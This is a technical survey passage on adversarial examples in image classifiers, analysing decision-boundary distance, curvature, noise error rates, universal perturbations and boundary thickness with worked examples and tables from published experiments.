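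The brackets are 0.875 and 1.45 at the largest permitted curvature, and both are 1 for a flat boundary. A multiclass version excludes other classes whose boundaries are too far away to matter.

The table shows how strict the condition is in the example, with $\delta = 0.05$.

| Subspace dimension $m$ | Predicted distance | Largest curvature allowed | Smallest radius allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.0000006 | 1.7 million |
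| 30 | 1.0 | 0.008 | 130 |
| 768 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 2.3 |

At $m = 1$ the boundary could deviate from a plane by no more than 0.001 across the whole cube of images. Much of this strictness comes from $\zeta_2$, which is about 1,090 at $m = 1$ because the upper bound has to cover directions almost parallel to the boundary. But even with $\zeta_2 = 1$ the radius would have to be at least 1,500, so the theorem is of little use for single random directions in a trained network. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the $\sqrt{d}$ law could still hold approximately where the condition fails. Fawzi and colleagues note that weaker conditions suffice if the general shape of the boundary is known.

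### The 2016 experiments

Fawzi and colleagues tested the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law on LeNet and on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and the deeper VGG-19. For each network, they took 1,000 random images and drew a new subspace for each one. They used a method similar to DeepFool to search for the shortest perturbation in the subspace and in the full space, then divided the ratio of the subspace length to the full-space length by $\sqrt{d/m}$. An average of 1 means the law holds on average.

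The table gives averages and standard deviations. The last column is calculated for a single flat boundary at $m = d/100$. Its values are slightly above 1 when $m$ is small because subspaces nearly parallel to the boundary raise the average.

| Network | $m = d/4$ | $m = d/16$ | $m = d/64$ | $m = d/100$ | Flat, $m = d/100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 |
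| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.03 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 |

The law is accurate to within 10% for all four networks. A boundary that curved around the images like the sphere of radius 1 would give about 0.35 at $m = d/100$ on CIFAR-10, so the experiments rule out strong inward bending in all directions. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet values are slightly above those for a flat boundary, possibly because the boundaries bend slightly away from the images or because the search works less well in a small subspace. The MNIST value is below 1.11, perhaps because there are nine rival classes and a random subspace can come closer to a boundary other than the nearest one.

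Fawzi and colleagues infer that the curvature $\kappa$ is small, but they never measured it, and the ratios don't establish that it is small. Suppose the boundary bends towards the input with radius 1 in ten of its 3,071 dimensions and is flat in the others. Its curvature is then over a hundred times what the theorem allows at $m = 30$. Yet the bending shortens the typical distance in a random 30-dimensional subspace by only about 2%, because such a subspace barely overlaps with the ten curved directions. Curvatures of opposite sign can also cancel. The experiments therefore show that the boundary is nearly flat on average over random directions, but they could easily miss a few strongly curved directions.

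Fawzi and colleagues instead drew slices along the minimal perturbation and a random direction. In these slices, the boundary between any two classes looks almost flat, with sharp corners only where the boundaries of different classes meet. They report that the curvature estimated from one such slice satisfies their condition for $m$ as small as $d/1{,}000$, although they acknowledge that this isn't the theorem's $\kappa$. The slices would also miss a small number of curved directions. Paiton and colleagues later computed principal curvatures for a CIFAR-10 network and found them notably smaller in random subspaces than in adversarial ones.

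The ratio also depends on the search, and comes out too low if the search overestimates the distance by a larger factor in the full space than in the subspace. This matters less for LeNet than it would for a modern residual network, on which DeepFool does much worse. The smallest subspaces in the table have about 8 dimensions on MNIST and 1,500 on ImageNet, so the table doesn't test the $\sqrt{d}$ law for single random directions.

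### Other norms and other dimensions

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the same scaling with a different attack and a more modern network. They ran projected gradient descent against a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, changing only a random subset of $m$ of the $d$ pixel values, and recorded the attack's success rate at each perturbation size $\varepsilon$. With Euclidean perturbations, the success curves for different $m$ nearly coincide when plotted against $\varepsilon\sqrt{m/d}$. This is stronger evidence than an average ratio because it shows that the whole distribution of distances scales as predicted. They found the same pattern for smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

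For the maximum norm, the curves coincide when plotted against $\varepsilon\, m/d$ instead. The affine example shows why. If all 3,072 weights have the same magnitude, each has magnitude $20/\sqrt{3072} = 0.36$. Changing 30 values by $\varepsilon$ each then changes $F$ by at most $30 \times 0.36\,\varepsilon = 10.8\,\varepsilon$, so reaching the boundary from $F = 2$ takes $\varepsilon = 0.185$. This is $d/m = 102$ times the 0.0018 needed when all the values can change. The Euclidean length of the same change is $0.185\sqrt{30} = 1.0$, as the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law predicts.

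Godfrey and colleagues derive both scalings from a linear model and take their results to support the view that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour. They didn't measure curvature either, and random subsets of pixels would also mostly miss a few strongly curved directions.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples become consistently easier to craft as image resolution rises. On its VegSeed dataset, the mean squared change per value fell 15-fold, from 0.00067 at 64 pixels per side to 0.000043 at 400. But the number of pixels grew 39-fold, so the Euclidean length of the perturbations increased by a factor of about 1.6. The perturbations become less visible because they spread over more pixels, even though the distance to the boundary, as estimated by the attack, doesn't shrink.

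### Gaussian noise and the error rate

Researchers usually test robustness to random noise by adding an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel value. For an affine classifier, the noise $sg$ changes $F$ by $s\, w \cdot g$, which is normally distributed with standard deviation $s\|w\|_2$. The label changes when this pushes $F$ below zero, so the error rate is

$$\mu = \Phi\Big(-\frac{F}{s\,\|w\|_2}\Big) = \Phi\Big(-\frac{\Delta}{s}\Big),$$

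where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the example, $s = 0.05$ gives $\Phi(-2) = 2.3\%$. The dimension doesn't appear in the formula, but the typical length of the noise is $s\sqrt{d} = 2.8$, or 28 times the distance to the boundary. If the boundary were the sphere of radius 1, nearly every noisy copy would be outside it and the error rate would be close to 100%.

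Solving for the distance gives $\Delta = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, so for a flat boundary the error rate in noise determines the distance to the nearest error. For example, an error rate of 1% at $s = 0.1$ implies a distance of 0.23.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested this relation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For each test image, they found the $s$ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then estimated the distance to the nearest error with projected gradient descent. If the boundary is flat, this distance should be 2.33 times $s$. Most of the results were close to this value, both for normally trained networks and those trained on noisy images. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as expected, given how often the networks fail in noise.

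The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the line, with distances larger than its errors in noise would imply. Either a boundary that bends around the image or an attack that misses nearer errors would produce this pattern. The attack also had a perturbation limit of 1, so it could not measure larger distances. The plots show medians of groups of 50 images, so we can infer little from them about single images.

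For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the distance to the boundary depended heavily on the rival class. With $s = 0.08$, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a boundary with this class at distance 0.246, and a targeted attack found it at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a point classified as an indri, a kind of lemur, at distance 0.024. If that boundary were flat, 38% of noisy copies would be on the indri side.

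MNIST is an exception to the general pattern. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. It resists small maximum-norm perturbations, but in Gaussian noise with $s = 0.3$ its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a normally trained network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned to threshold its inputs, which makes it far from linear. For such a network, the error rate in noise does not reliably indicate the distance to the decision boundary.

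The error rate in noise is still a useful check on gradient-based attacks, because measuring it requires no gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed robust only because they made gradients useless, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But the check can't confirm very large distances. On a flat boundary, a distance of 5 would imply an error rate below $10^{-15}$ even at $s = 0.6$, which is too low to measure by sampling.

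### What holds for any boundary

The formula $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ also appears in two results that don't assume a flat boundary, but neither gives the distance from the original image to the network's own boundary.

The first is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a share $\mu < 1/2$ of noisy copies are errors, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ for any shape of the error set. A flat boundary attains this maximum. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found that the median distances for their five networks were close to the maximum. However, these distances are measured from the noisy copies, which are far from the original image.

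The second is the guarantee of randomized smoothing, which replaces the network with a smoothed classifier that runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. If a share $p > 1/2$ of all possible noisy copies get that label, no perturbation shorter than $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change it. Since $p = 1 - \mu$, this is the same number as before, but it is now a proven lower bound for the smoothed classifier rather than the network. In practice $p$ is estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

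On the sphere of radius 1, about 1% of noisy copies cross the boundary when $s = 0.0072$, and the formula gives 0.016. This is six times smaller than the network's actual distance of 0.1. However, the vote moves the smoothed classifier's boundary inward to about 0.017 from the input, so 0.016 is a correct and nearly exact guarantee for that classifier.

### Between the average and the worst case

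Semi-random noise moves from random to worst-case perturbations by enlarging the subspace. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, instead change how they average the loss $L$ over random perturbations $\delta$ within a fixed region:

$$\|L\|_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[L(x + \delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

With $q = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $q$ grows, high losses count for more, and in the limit only the largest loss matters. Suppose the loss is 10 on one millionth of the region and zero elsewhere. The result is 0.00001 for $q = 1$, 2.5 for $q = 10$ and 9.9 for $q = 1{,}000$.

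Plain random sampling almost never finds the rare perturbations that dominate when $q$ is large. Rice and colleagues therefore use a Markov chain that follows the gradient towards high losses while still sampling from a known distribution. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network at $q = 1{,}000$, plain sampling with 500 draws gave an estimate of 1.2, and the Markov chain gave 5.0. Both methods tend to underestimate, so the higher estimate is better.

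The table gives their Markov-chain estimates for three CIFAR-10 networks under perturbations of up to 0.03 in the maximum norm. The last column is the highest loss that projected gradient descent found, averaged over images.

| Training | $q = 1$ | $q = 10$ | $q = 100$ | $q = 1{,}000$ | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.1 |
| With random perturbations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.2 |
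| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.4 |

The normally trained network's worst loss is 40 times its average, while the adversarially trained network's is twice its average. The normally trained network has the lower loss at $q = 1$ but the higher loss from $q = 10$ onwards, so which network is more robust depends on how much weight rare perturbations get. Training with random perturbations lowers the average loss most but leaves the worst case nearly as bad as normal training does. These results measure loss rather than distance to the boundary.

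## Which directions are curved, and how many lead to a nearby boundary

The 2016 experiments found that decision boundaries look nearly flat in random subspaces, but random subspaces could easily miss a few strongly curved directions. Later work measured curvature in all directions and found such directions. Researchers have also tested flatness by counting how many perpendicular directions lead from an image to a nearby boundary.

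### The curvature profile near images

Fawzi and colleagues (2017) measured boundary curvature in two networks, LeNet and the deeper Network in Network (NiN), using 1,000 random CIFAR-10 validation images. For each image they searched for the nearest boundary point and computed all the principal curvatures there, then averaged the curvature profiles over the images. In both networks the large majority of principal curvatures were approximately zero. The boundary was clearly curved along the remaining directions, some towards the image and some away from it, with more bending away. They report the same asymmetry for a wide range of networks and datasets.

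The average curvature near an image is therefore negative. One of the paper's tables most likely describes the same shape with the opposite sign. It lists a positive average for 97% of images with LeNet and 94% with NiN, but the paper's printed formula is positive when the boundary bends away from the image.

Moving an image just across the boundary reverses the sign of the boundary's curvature as seen from the image. Fawzi and colleagues used this change of sign to detect adversarial examples. On ImageNet with GoogLeNet, the test was more than 95% accurate and recovered the original label for 92% of perturbed images. With VGG-19, it recovered the label for 74%. Multiplying the perturbations by 2 or 5 made detection less accurate because the images were then farther past the boundary. These results support the asymmetry on ImageNet, where computing a full curvature profile would take too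 long.

### Directions that images share

Fawzi and colleagues tested whether the boundary curves along the same directions near different images. They collected the most curved directions at boundary points near 100 training images and extracted the directions these had in common. They then measured LeNet's curvature along the shared directions at 1,000 boundary points near images they hadn't used, and divided it by the average magnitude of the curvature in random directions. The boundary was much more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones. Viewed as pictures, these directions are small, localized stripe patterns.

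The first 200 shared directions span 6.5% of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. A random vector has about $\sqrt{200/3072} = 0.255$ of its length in a subspace of that size, which matches the 0.25 that the paper reports. Adversarial perturbations had 0.64 of their length in the subspace on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN. The difference between two random images had only 0.10 and 0.09, so images differ very little in the directions where the boundary is most curved.

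LeNet's predictions also changed more readily under noise inside this subspace than under noise outside it. Fawzi and colleagues connect this sensitivity to curvature, but a flat boundary would produce much of it too. If 0.64 of the normal's length lies in the subspace, a random direction typically meets a flat boundary at $\sqrt{200}/0.64 = 22$ times the minimum distance inside the subspace and $\sqrt{2872}/0.77 = 70$ times outside it. The noise experiment therefore can't separate the effects of curvature from those of the boundary's orientation.

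### Universal perturbations

One universal perturbation can change the labels of most images, which is surprising because the minimal perturbation is different for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived conditions for universal perturbations under two models of the boundary.

In the first model, the boundary near each image is flat, and the normals for different images lie close to a common subspace of $m$ dimensions. A random vector $v$ in that subspace has a substantial component along most of the normals, so a length of order $\sqrt{m}$ times the distance to the boundary is enough to reach the boundary for most images. Because a flat boundary can be crossed in only one direction, the theorem guarantees only that either $v$ or $-v$ changes the label. The normals span nine dimensions for an affine classifier with ten classes, but in deep networks they span many more dimensions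 than there are classes, so the length in the theorem is too large to explain the small universal perturbations that researchers find.

In the second model the boundary bends towards the images in a shared set of directions. Suppose that it is at distance $\Delta = 0.1$ and has curvature $\kappa$ towards the image in direction $v$, where $v$ is perpendicular to the normal. After a step of length $t$, the boundary has come closer by about $\kappa t^2/2$, so the step reaches the boundary at

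$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\Delta}{\kappa}}.$$

This is 0.45 for $\kappa = 1$ and 1.4 for $\kappa = 0.1$, compared with 5.5 for a typical random direction and a flat boundary. Both $v$ and $-v$ work, and $v$ needn't be related to the image's own normal. If the boundary bends towards most images in direction $v$, the same vector can therefore change most of their labels. The theorem makes this precise for an $m$-dimensional subspace in which the boundary bends towards nearly all images in nearly all directions. In units where $\Delta = 1$, it guarantees a universal perturbation of length

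$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}}\,\frac{1}{\kappa} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}},$$

which leaves the labels of at most a share $\delta$ of the images unchanged, plus a small allowance for directions that don't meet the curvature condition. The proof also gives a method for finding these perturbations, because random vectors from the subspace will do.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this method on LeNet. They built the subspace from the boundary near 100 CIFAR-10 training images, keeping the directions with the largest positive average curvature. Near 1,000 validation images, the average curvature within the subspace was strongly positive when the subspace was small. Random vectors from it changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images, and they were only a fifth as long as random noise must be to fool the network on most images. An earlier algorithm for universal perturbations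 did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from a subspace built from the normals, as in the flat model, changed fewer labels.

That control is better evidence for curvature than the noise experiment because it compares the curved directions with those that would be most vulnerable if the boundary were flat. But the two subspaces can overlap, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate curvature.

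The perturbations drawn from the curved subspace were very different, with cosines below 0.1 between them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues think this explains why retraining a network on universal perturbations helps little, since other directions in the subspace can still fool it. The subspaces for LeNet and NiN also shared some directions, which could explain why a universal perturbation for one network often fools another.

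### Does the network need its curved directions?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest making networks robust by suppressing the shared directions in which the boundary bends towards images. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr argue that this would reduce accuracy, because the network uses the same directions to classify.

Their main experiment removed most of the information from each image. For each class, they ranked directions by the average curvature of the boundary between that class and its neighbours. They then set an image's components along all but the top-ranked directions to zero and ran the network on the result. The networks often kept much of their accuracy, on test images as well as training images, with a fairly small number of strongly curved directions, but did far worse with the same number of the flattest directions. Whether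 the boundary curved towards the images or away from them made little difference. Adversarial perturbations from three attacks were concentrated in the same subspaces that gave high accuracy.

Jetley and colleagues also tracked how class scores changed along single directions. Adding a faint diamond-stripe pattern to a photograph of a deer, for example, made NiN label it a frog. The same pattern raised the frog score of most images by a similar amount, whatever they showed.

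One experiment discarded directions from the input to AlexNet, an ImageNet network, by shrinking 2,000 test images from 227 to 100 pixels per side and enlarging them again. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. Perturbations designed for the original network changed every label before the resizing but only 42% afterwards. Lengthening the perturbations removed most of this apparent gain in robustness. They changed 75% of labels at five times their original length and 88% at ten times.

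These results show which directions normally trained networks use, but a network trained in another way might not use the same ones. The role of curvature is also less clear than the ranking suggests. Jetley and colleagues didn't project the second derivatives onto the tangent plane, so their "curved" directions can include part of the normal, along which the scores change fastest anyway. When they ranked directions using only DeepFool's minimal perturbations, without second derivatives, accuracy followed the same pattern. The evidence therefore links classification to the directions in which scores change steeply, and these largely coincide with the curved ones.

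### Counting directions to a flat boundary

The number of perpendicular directions that lead to a nearby boundary might seem to measure its shape. It depends heavily on how one chooses the directions. Suppose a flat boundary with unit normal $n$ lies at distance $\Delta$. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ along a unit vector $r_i$ reaches it if $n \cdot r_i \ge \Delta/\varepsilon$. For perpendicular vectors the squares of $n \cdot r_i$ add up to at most 1, so the number that can reach the boundary is at most

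$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\Delta^2} \right\rfloor,$$

or $d$ if that is smaller. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this gives 25 directions. Each is tilted by the same angle to the normal, and none is the normal itself.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used this construction to count adversarial directions on MNIST. They built perpendicular perturbations around the gradient of the loss, with Euclidean length up to 5, and counted how many changed the label. For a fully connected network, the average was 44, with more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. For convolutional networks, an average of 15 changed the label and 2 also fooled a second network.

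A flat boundary at distance 0.75 would also give 44 directions, so the count doesn't show that the boundary bends. Tramèr and colleagues take the success of the method as further evidence that networks behave too linearly. They report that random perturbations of length 5 from the span of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time. A single flat boundary could produce that rate only if the samples combined the directions with mostly positive weights, because $v$ and $-v$ can't both cross it.

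Paiton and colleagues object that these directions weren't perpendicular. Tramèr and colleagues clip every perturbed image to the valid pixel range before giving it to the network, which can change the direction of the perturbation. For example, the perturbations (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3) are perpendicular. But if they are applied to two pixels with values 0 and 0.5, the first pixel can't go below 0, so clipping changes the second perturbation to (0, 0.3), which is at 45 degrees to the first. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped perturbations was perpendicular.

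The objection is correct, and it matters most on MNIST, where most pixels are already at a limit of the allowed range. The clipped perturbations may still span many dimensions, but the formula for $k$ no longer applies to them, and 44 isn't a count of perpendicular directions that lead to misclassified images.

### Fifty directions, nearest first

Paiton and colleagues used a different search, which looks for the nearest boundary point at every step. They ran it on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, all correctly classified by the networks under study:

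1. Search for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, considering only valid images.
2. Search again with the added requirement that the new perturbation be perpendicular to all earlier ones.
3. Repeat the second step until there are 50 perturbations.
4. In the subspace spanned by the first $m$ of them, draw 100 random directions and search along each one for the boundary.

The optimization enforces perpendicularity and the pixel range as constraints, so nothing is clipped afterwards. The search stopped after finding 50 directions for every image, so each image has at least 50 and may have many more.

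The table shows how the distance grows for the normally trained ResNet-50. Each entry is the number of images, out of 100, for which the boundary in that direction is farther than the distance on the left. The counts come from dividing the published accuracies by 95.25%, the network's accuracy on unperturbed images.

| Distance | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 5 | Direction 10 |
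|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 66 | 74 | 83 | 88 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The median distance to the boundary is slightly above 0.1 in the first direction and still below 0.25 in the tenth. It grows fastest over the first few directions. People notice the perturbations only beyond the fiftieth direction. A normally trained WideResNet gave similar distances.

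The distance to the boundary in directions between the perpendicular axes also grew smoothly as the subspace got larger. For one image, the average distance over random directions in the 50-dimensional subspace was only 0.093. In some other cases, the boundary was much farther away between the axes than along them. These averages exclude directions where the boundary point falls outside the valid pixel range, which can be up to 60% of the sampled directions for the normally trained network. Distant points are more likely to be out of range, so the averages probably underestimate the distance to the boundary.

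### Why a flat boundary can't explain them

If the boundary is flat, the first search finds the normal, and every direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to the boundary. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) notes that no perturbation in a subspace orthogonal to the gradient brings an input closer to the boundary. A search for the nearest point therefore finds only one direction, but the construction by Tramèr and colleagues can find 25 to the same boundary because it avoids the normal.

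With ten classes there are nine rivals, and in an affine classifier each rival's region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Let $\delta_1$ be the shortest valid perturbation that leads into one such region. Any other perturbation $\delta$ into that region must satisfy

$$\delta \cdot \delta_1 \ge \|\delta_1\|_2^2,$$

because otherwise a small step from $\delta_1$ towards $\delta$ would give a shorter perturbation into the same region. The right side is positive, so $\delta$ can't be perpendicular to $\delta_1$. The same argument applies to each later search within the subspace that remains, so the search finds at most one direction per rival and nine in total. Limits on pixel values don't change this, since the cube of valid images is also convex.

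At least six of the fifty directions must lead to the same rival, because there are only nine rivals. That rival's region can't be convex near the image, since a boundary that only bends away from the image, like the surface of a ball seen from outside, would allow at most one direction per rival. Either the boundary bends towards the image in some directions, or the region has several separate parts nearby.

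This argument assumes that each search finds the true minimum, which Paiton and colleagues can't guarantee. If the first perturbation is tilted away from a flat boundary's normal, later searches can still move partly along that normal and reach the same boundary. But one flat boundary could account for 50 perpendicular directions at a distance of 0.25 only if it were at most $0.25/\sqrt{50} = 0.035$ from the image. The first search typically found a distance of about 0.1, so it would have had to miss a boundary nearly three times closer. Nine flat boundaries and a consistently poor search would weaken this requirement, so the case for bending depends on a reasonably good optimizer.

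### Fifty directions and a nearly flat boundary

A boundary can be close to an image in fifty directions and still look almost flat in random subspaces. Suppose it lies at distance 0.1 from a CIFAR-10 image, bends towards the image with curvature 5 in 49 directions, and bends away with curvature 0.1 in the other 3,022. The search finds the boundary at 0.1 along the normal, then at $\sqrt{2 \times 0.1/5} = 0.2$ along 49 more directions. A random direction in the subspace spanned by these 50 directions also meets the boundary at about 0.2. If the boundary were flat, the typical distance would be 0.7.

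The average principal curvature is $(49 \times 5 - 3022 \times 0.1)/3071 = -0.02$, which is negative because the many directions with weak negative curvature outweigh the few with strong positive curvature. In a random ten-dimensional subspace, the principal curvatures would typically lie between about −0.08 and 0.07. The shortest perturbation in a random 30-dimensional subspace would be about 0.89, only an eighth shorter than for a flat boundary. That is more inward bending than the 2016 experiments found on LeNet, but those experiments used older networks.

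Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 of the images, using the first ten adversarial directions of each. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. Curvatures were notably larger within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones, as in the example. In the normally trained network, the average curvature over all directions tended to be negative, which agrees with the 2017 profile for LeNet and NiN. The boundary was less curved between two test images than at the nearby points found by the search.

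In the normally trained network, the average curvature within the adversarial subspace tended to be negative as well, which doesn't fit the strong positive curvature in the example. The rival regions may instead extend towards the image in several separate bulges. The boundary would bend away from the image at the tip of each bulge, and with several bulges, many directions would lead to a nearby boundary. This would also explain why the boundary is sometimes much farther away between the axes.

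Paiton and colleagues consider sharp protrusions unlikely because the sampled distances grow smoothly, but those samples exclude points beyond the pixel range. Curvature at a single point is also a poor guide to the boundary's shape over a distance of 0.1 or 0.2, since the boundary could bend away from the image at the nearest point and turn back towards it farther along. Measuring curvature along the paths between neighbouring boundary points would help to show whether this happens.

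In either case, the results count against the early idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets, because random directions within the adversarial subspace often reach the boundary close to the image. The results also count against the idea that the boundary is a single flat sheet.

The evidence is weaker for MNIST, where Paiton and colleagues used 500 test images. Their search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of them. The distance to the boundary also grew faster from one direction to the next. It exceeded 2 for 2% of images in the first direction, 49% in the third and 85% in the fifth. In six-dimensional subspaces of the normally trained network, 90% of the sampled directions met the boundary outside the valid pixel range. With so few directions available and so many samples discarded, the pixel limits affect the MNIST results at least as much as the shape of the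 boundary does.

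## Boundary thickness

The distance and curvature of a decision boundary depend only on where the surface $F = 0$ lies. Boundary thickness also depends on how quickly the network's probabilities change around that surface. Yang, Khanna and colleagues introduced the measure in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) and argued that thicker boundaries make networks more robust. A much larger comparison in 2023 found almost no relation between thickness and robust overfitting across all the networks it covered, but a clear one in narrower groups, such as networks trained with standard adversarial training and networks that had fitted their adversarial training data fairly well.

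### The definition

Take two points $x_r$ and $x_s$ that the network assigns to different classes $i$ and $j$. The segment between them consists of the points $x(t) = t\,x_r + (1-t)\,x_s$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. At each point, let $g_{ij} = p_i - p_j$ be the difference between the two classes' probabilities. With two classes, $g_{ij}$ is close to 1 where the network is confident of class $i$, 0 on the boundary, and close to −1 where it is confident of class $j$. For two thresholds $\alpha < \beta$ between −1 and 1, the boundary thickness is

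$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_s)}\Big[\, \|x_r - x_s\|_2 \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < g_{ij}(x(t)) < \beta\}\, dt \,\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 where the probability difference lies between the thresholds and 0 elsewhere, so the integral is the share of the segment where the indicator equals 1. Multiplying by the segment's length turns this share into a distance. For example, if a segment has length 0.4 and $g_{ij}$ lies between the thresholds on a quarter of it, the segment contributes 0.1. The expectation averages these contributions over pairs of points.

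With more than two classes, the thickness between $i$ and $j$ can include stretches where the network predicts a third class. For example, at a point with probabilities 0.2 for $i$, 0.1 for $j$ and 0.7 for another class, $g_{ij}$ is 0.1, so the point counts towards the thickness.

The result depends on how one chooses the pairs. For normally trained networks, Yang and colleagues used this procedure:

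1. Pick a random training image $x_r$ and a random target class other than the predicted one.
2. Run projected gradient descent towards the target class for 20 steps of size 0.2, keeping the perturbation's Euclidean length at or below 1.0. The result is $x_s$.
3. Evaluate the network at 128 evenly spaced points on the segment.
4. Add up the length of the parts where $g_{ij}$ lies between $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.75$.
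5. Average over 320 images.

Setting $\alpha = 0$ counts only the part of the segment on the image's own side of the boundary. Yang and colleagues expect thresholds of −0.75 and 0.75 to give about twice the thickness, by symmetry. They measured lengths on normalized images, with each colour channel divided by its standard deviation of about 0.2. Lengths are therefore about five times as large as on the scale from 0 to 1, where an attack of size 1.0 would measure about 0.2.

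Measuring thickness along segments between random training images with different labels takes less compute because it requires no attack. These segments usually cross the boundary at an oblique angle, which inflates the thickness. For a flat boundary, a segment at angle $\theta$ to the normal gives a value $1/\cos\theta$ times too large. Yang and colleagues got much larger values from random pairs, but their three training methods ranked in the same order with either method of measurement.

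### When thickness equals distance

When $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$ and $x_s$ is the boundary point nearest to $x_r$, $g_{ij}$ stays strictly between 0 and 1 between the two points. The whole segment therefore counts, and its length is the distance from $x_r$ to the boundary. The smallest such distance over all images and rival classes is the margin that a support vector machine maximizes, so thickness generalizes the margin in this sense.

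For $\beta$ below 1, thickness leaves out the part of the segment near the image where the network is more confident than the threshold. On a segment that crosses the boundary once, with $\alpha = 0$,

$$\text{thickness} = \text{distance to the boundary along the segment} - \text{length on which } g_{ij} \ge \beta.$$

Anything that thickness can reveal beyond distance therefore has to come from the last term, which depends on the network's confidence.

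### Thickness in the affine example

In the affine example, $F = 2$ at the input, $\|w\|_2 = 20$ and the boundary is at distance 0.1. With two classes the probability difference is

$$g = \frac{e^F - 1}{e^F + 1},$$

which equals 0.75 when $e^F = 7$. The score $F$ changes by 20 per unit of distance along the normal, so the surfaces $g = 0$ and $g = 0.75$ are $\ln 7 / 20 = 0.097$ apart. At the input itself $g$ is 0.76, just above the upper threshold, so nearly the entire path from the input to the boundary counts.

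Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the thickness without moving the boundary. The table shows this for segments that start at the input and follow the normal across the boundary.

| Scores multiplied by | Probability at the input | Distance | $\ln 7 / \Vert w\Vert_2$ | Measured thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
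| 10 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Doubling the scores halves the thickness without changing any input's label or the network's robustness, so comparing networks by thickness is risky. For example, a second affine classifier might have its boundary at distance 0.2 from the same input and a weight vector of norm 100. The smallest perturbation that changes the input's label is then twice as long as for the first classifier, but the thickness is $\ln 7/100 = 0.019$, a fifth of the first classifier's.

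Yang and colleagues give the general formula for linear classifiers, which makes the dependence on $\|w\|_2$ explicit. They also use it in a theorem about tilt, the angle between a linear classifier's boundary and the maximum-margin boundary. Among classifiers that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side, a larger norm allows a larger worst-case tilt. The proof scales up the weights of a tilted classifier, which makes its boundary thinner without turning it, so a thin boundary can be tilted but doesn't have to be.

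### Segments that are too short

The first row of the table shows one way the formula and the measurement can differ. With the scores halved, $g$ is 0.46 at the input, so the segment starts inside the counted range. The surface $g = 0.75$ lies behind the input, so the segment doesn't cross it. The measured thickness is then the distance from the input to the boundary, and making the network even less confident doesn't change it.

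A segment can also end too early. If the attack in the original example could move only 0.05, it would stop halfway to the boundary, at $F = 1$, and the part between the thresholds would measure 0.047 instead of 0.097. Strictly, the definition doesn't apply here, because it needs two classes and both end points have the same label. Averaging only over images whose label the attack changes avoids this, but on a robust network those are the images closest to the boundary.

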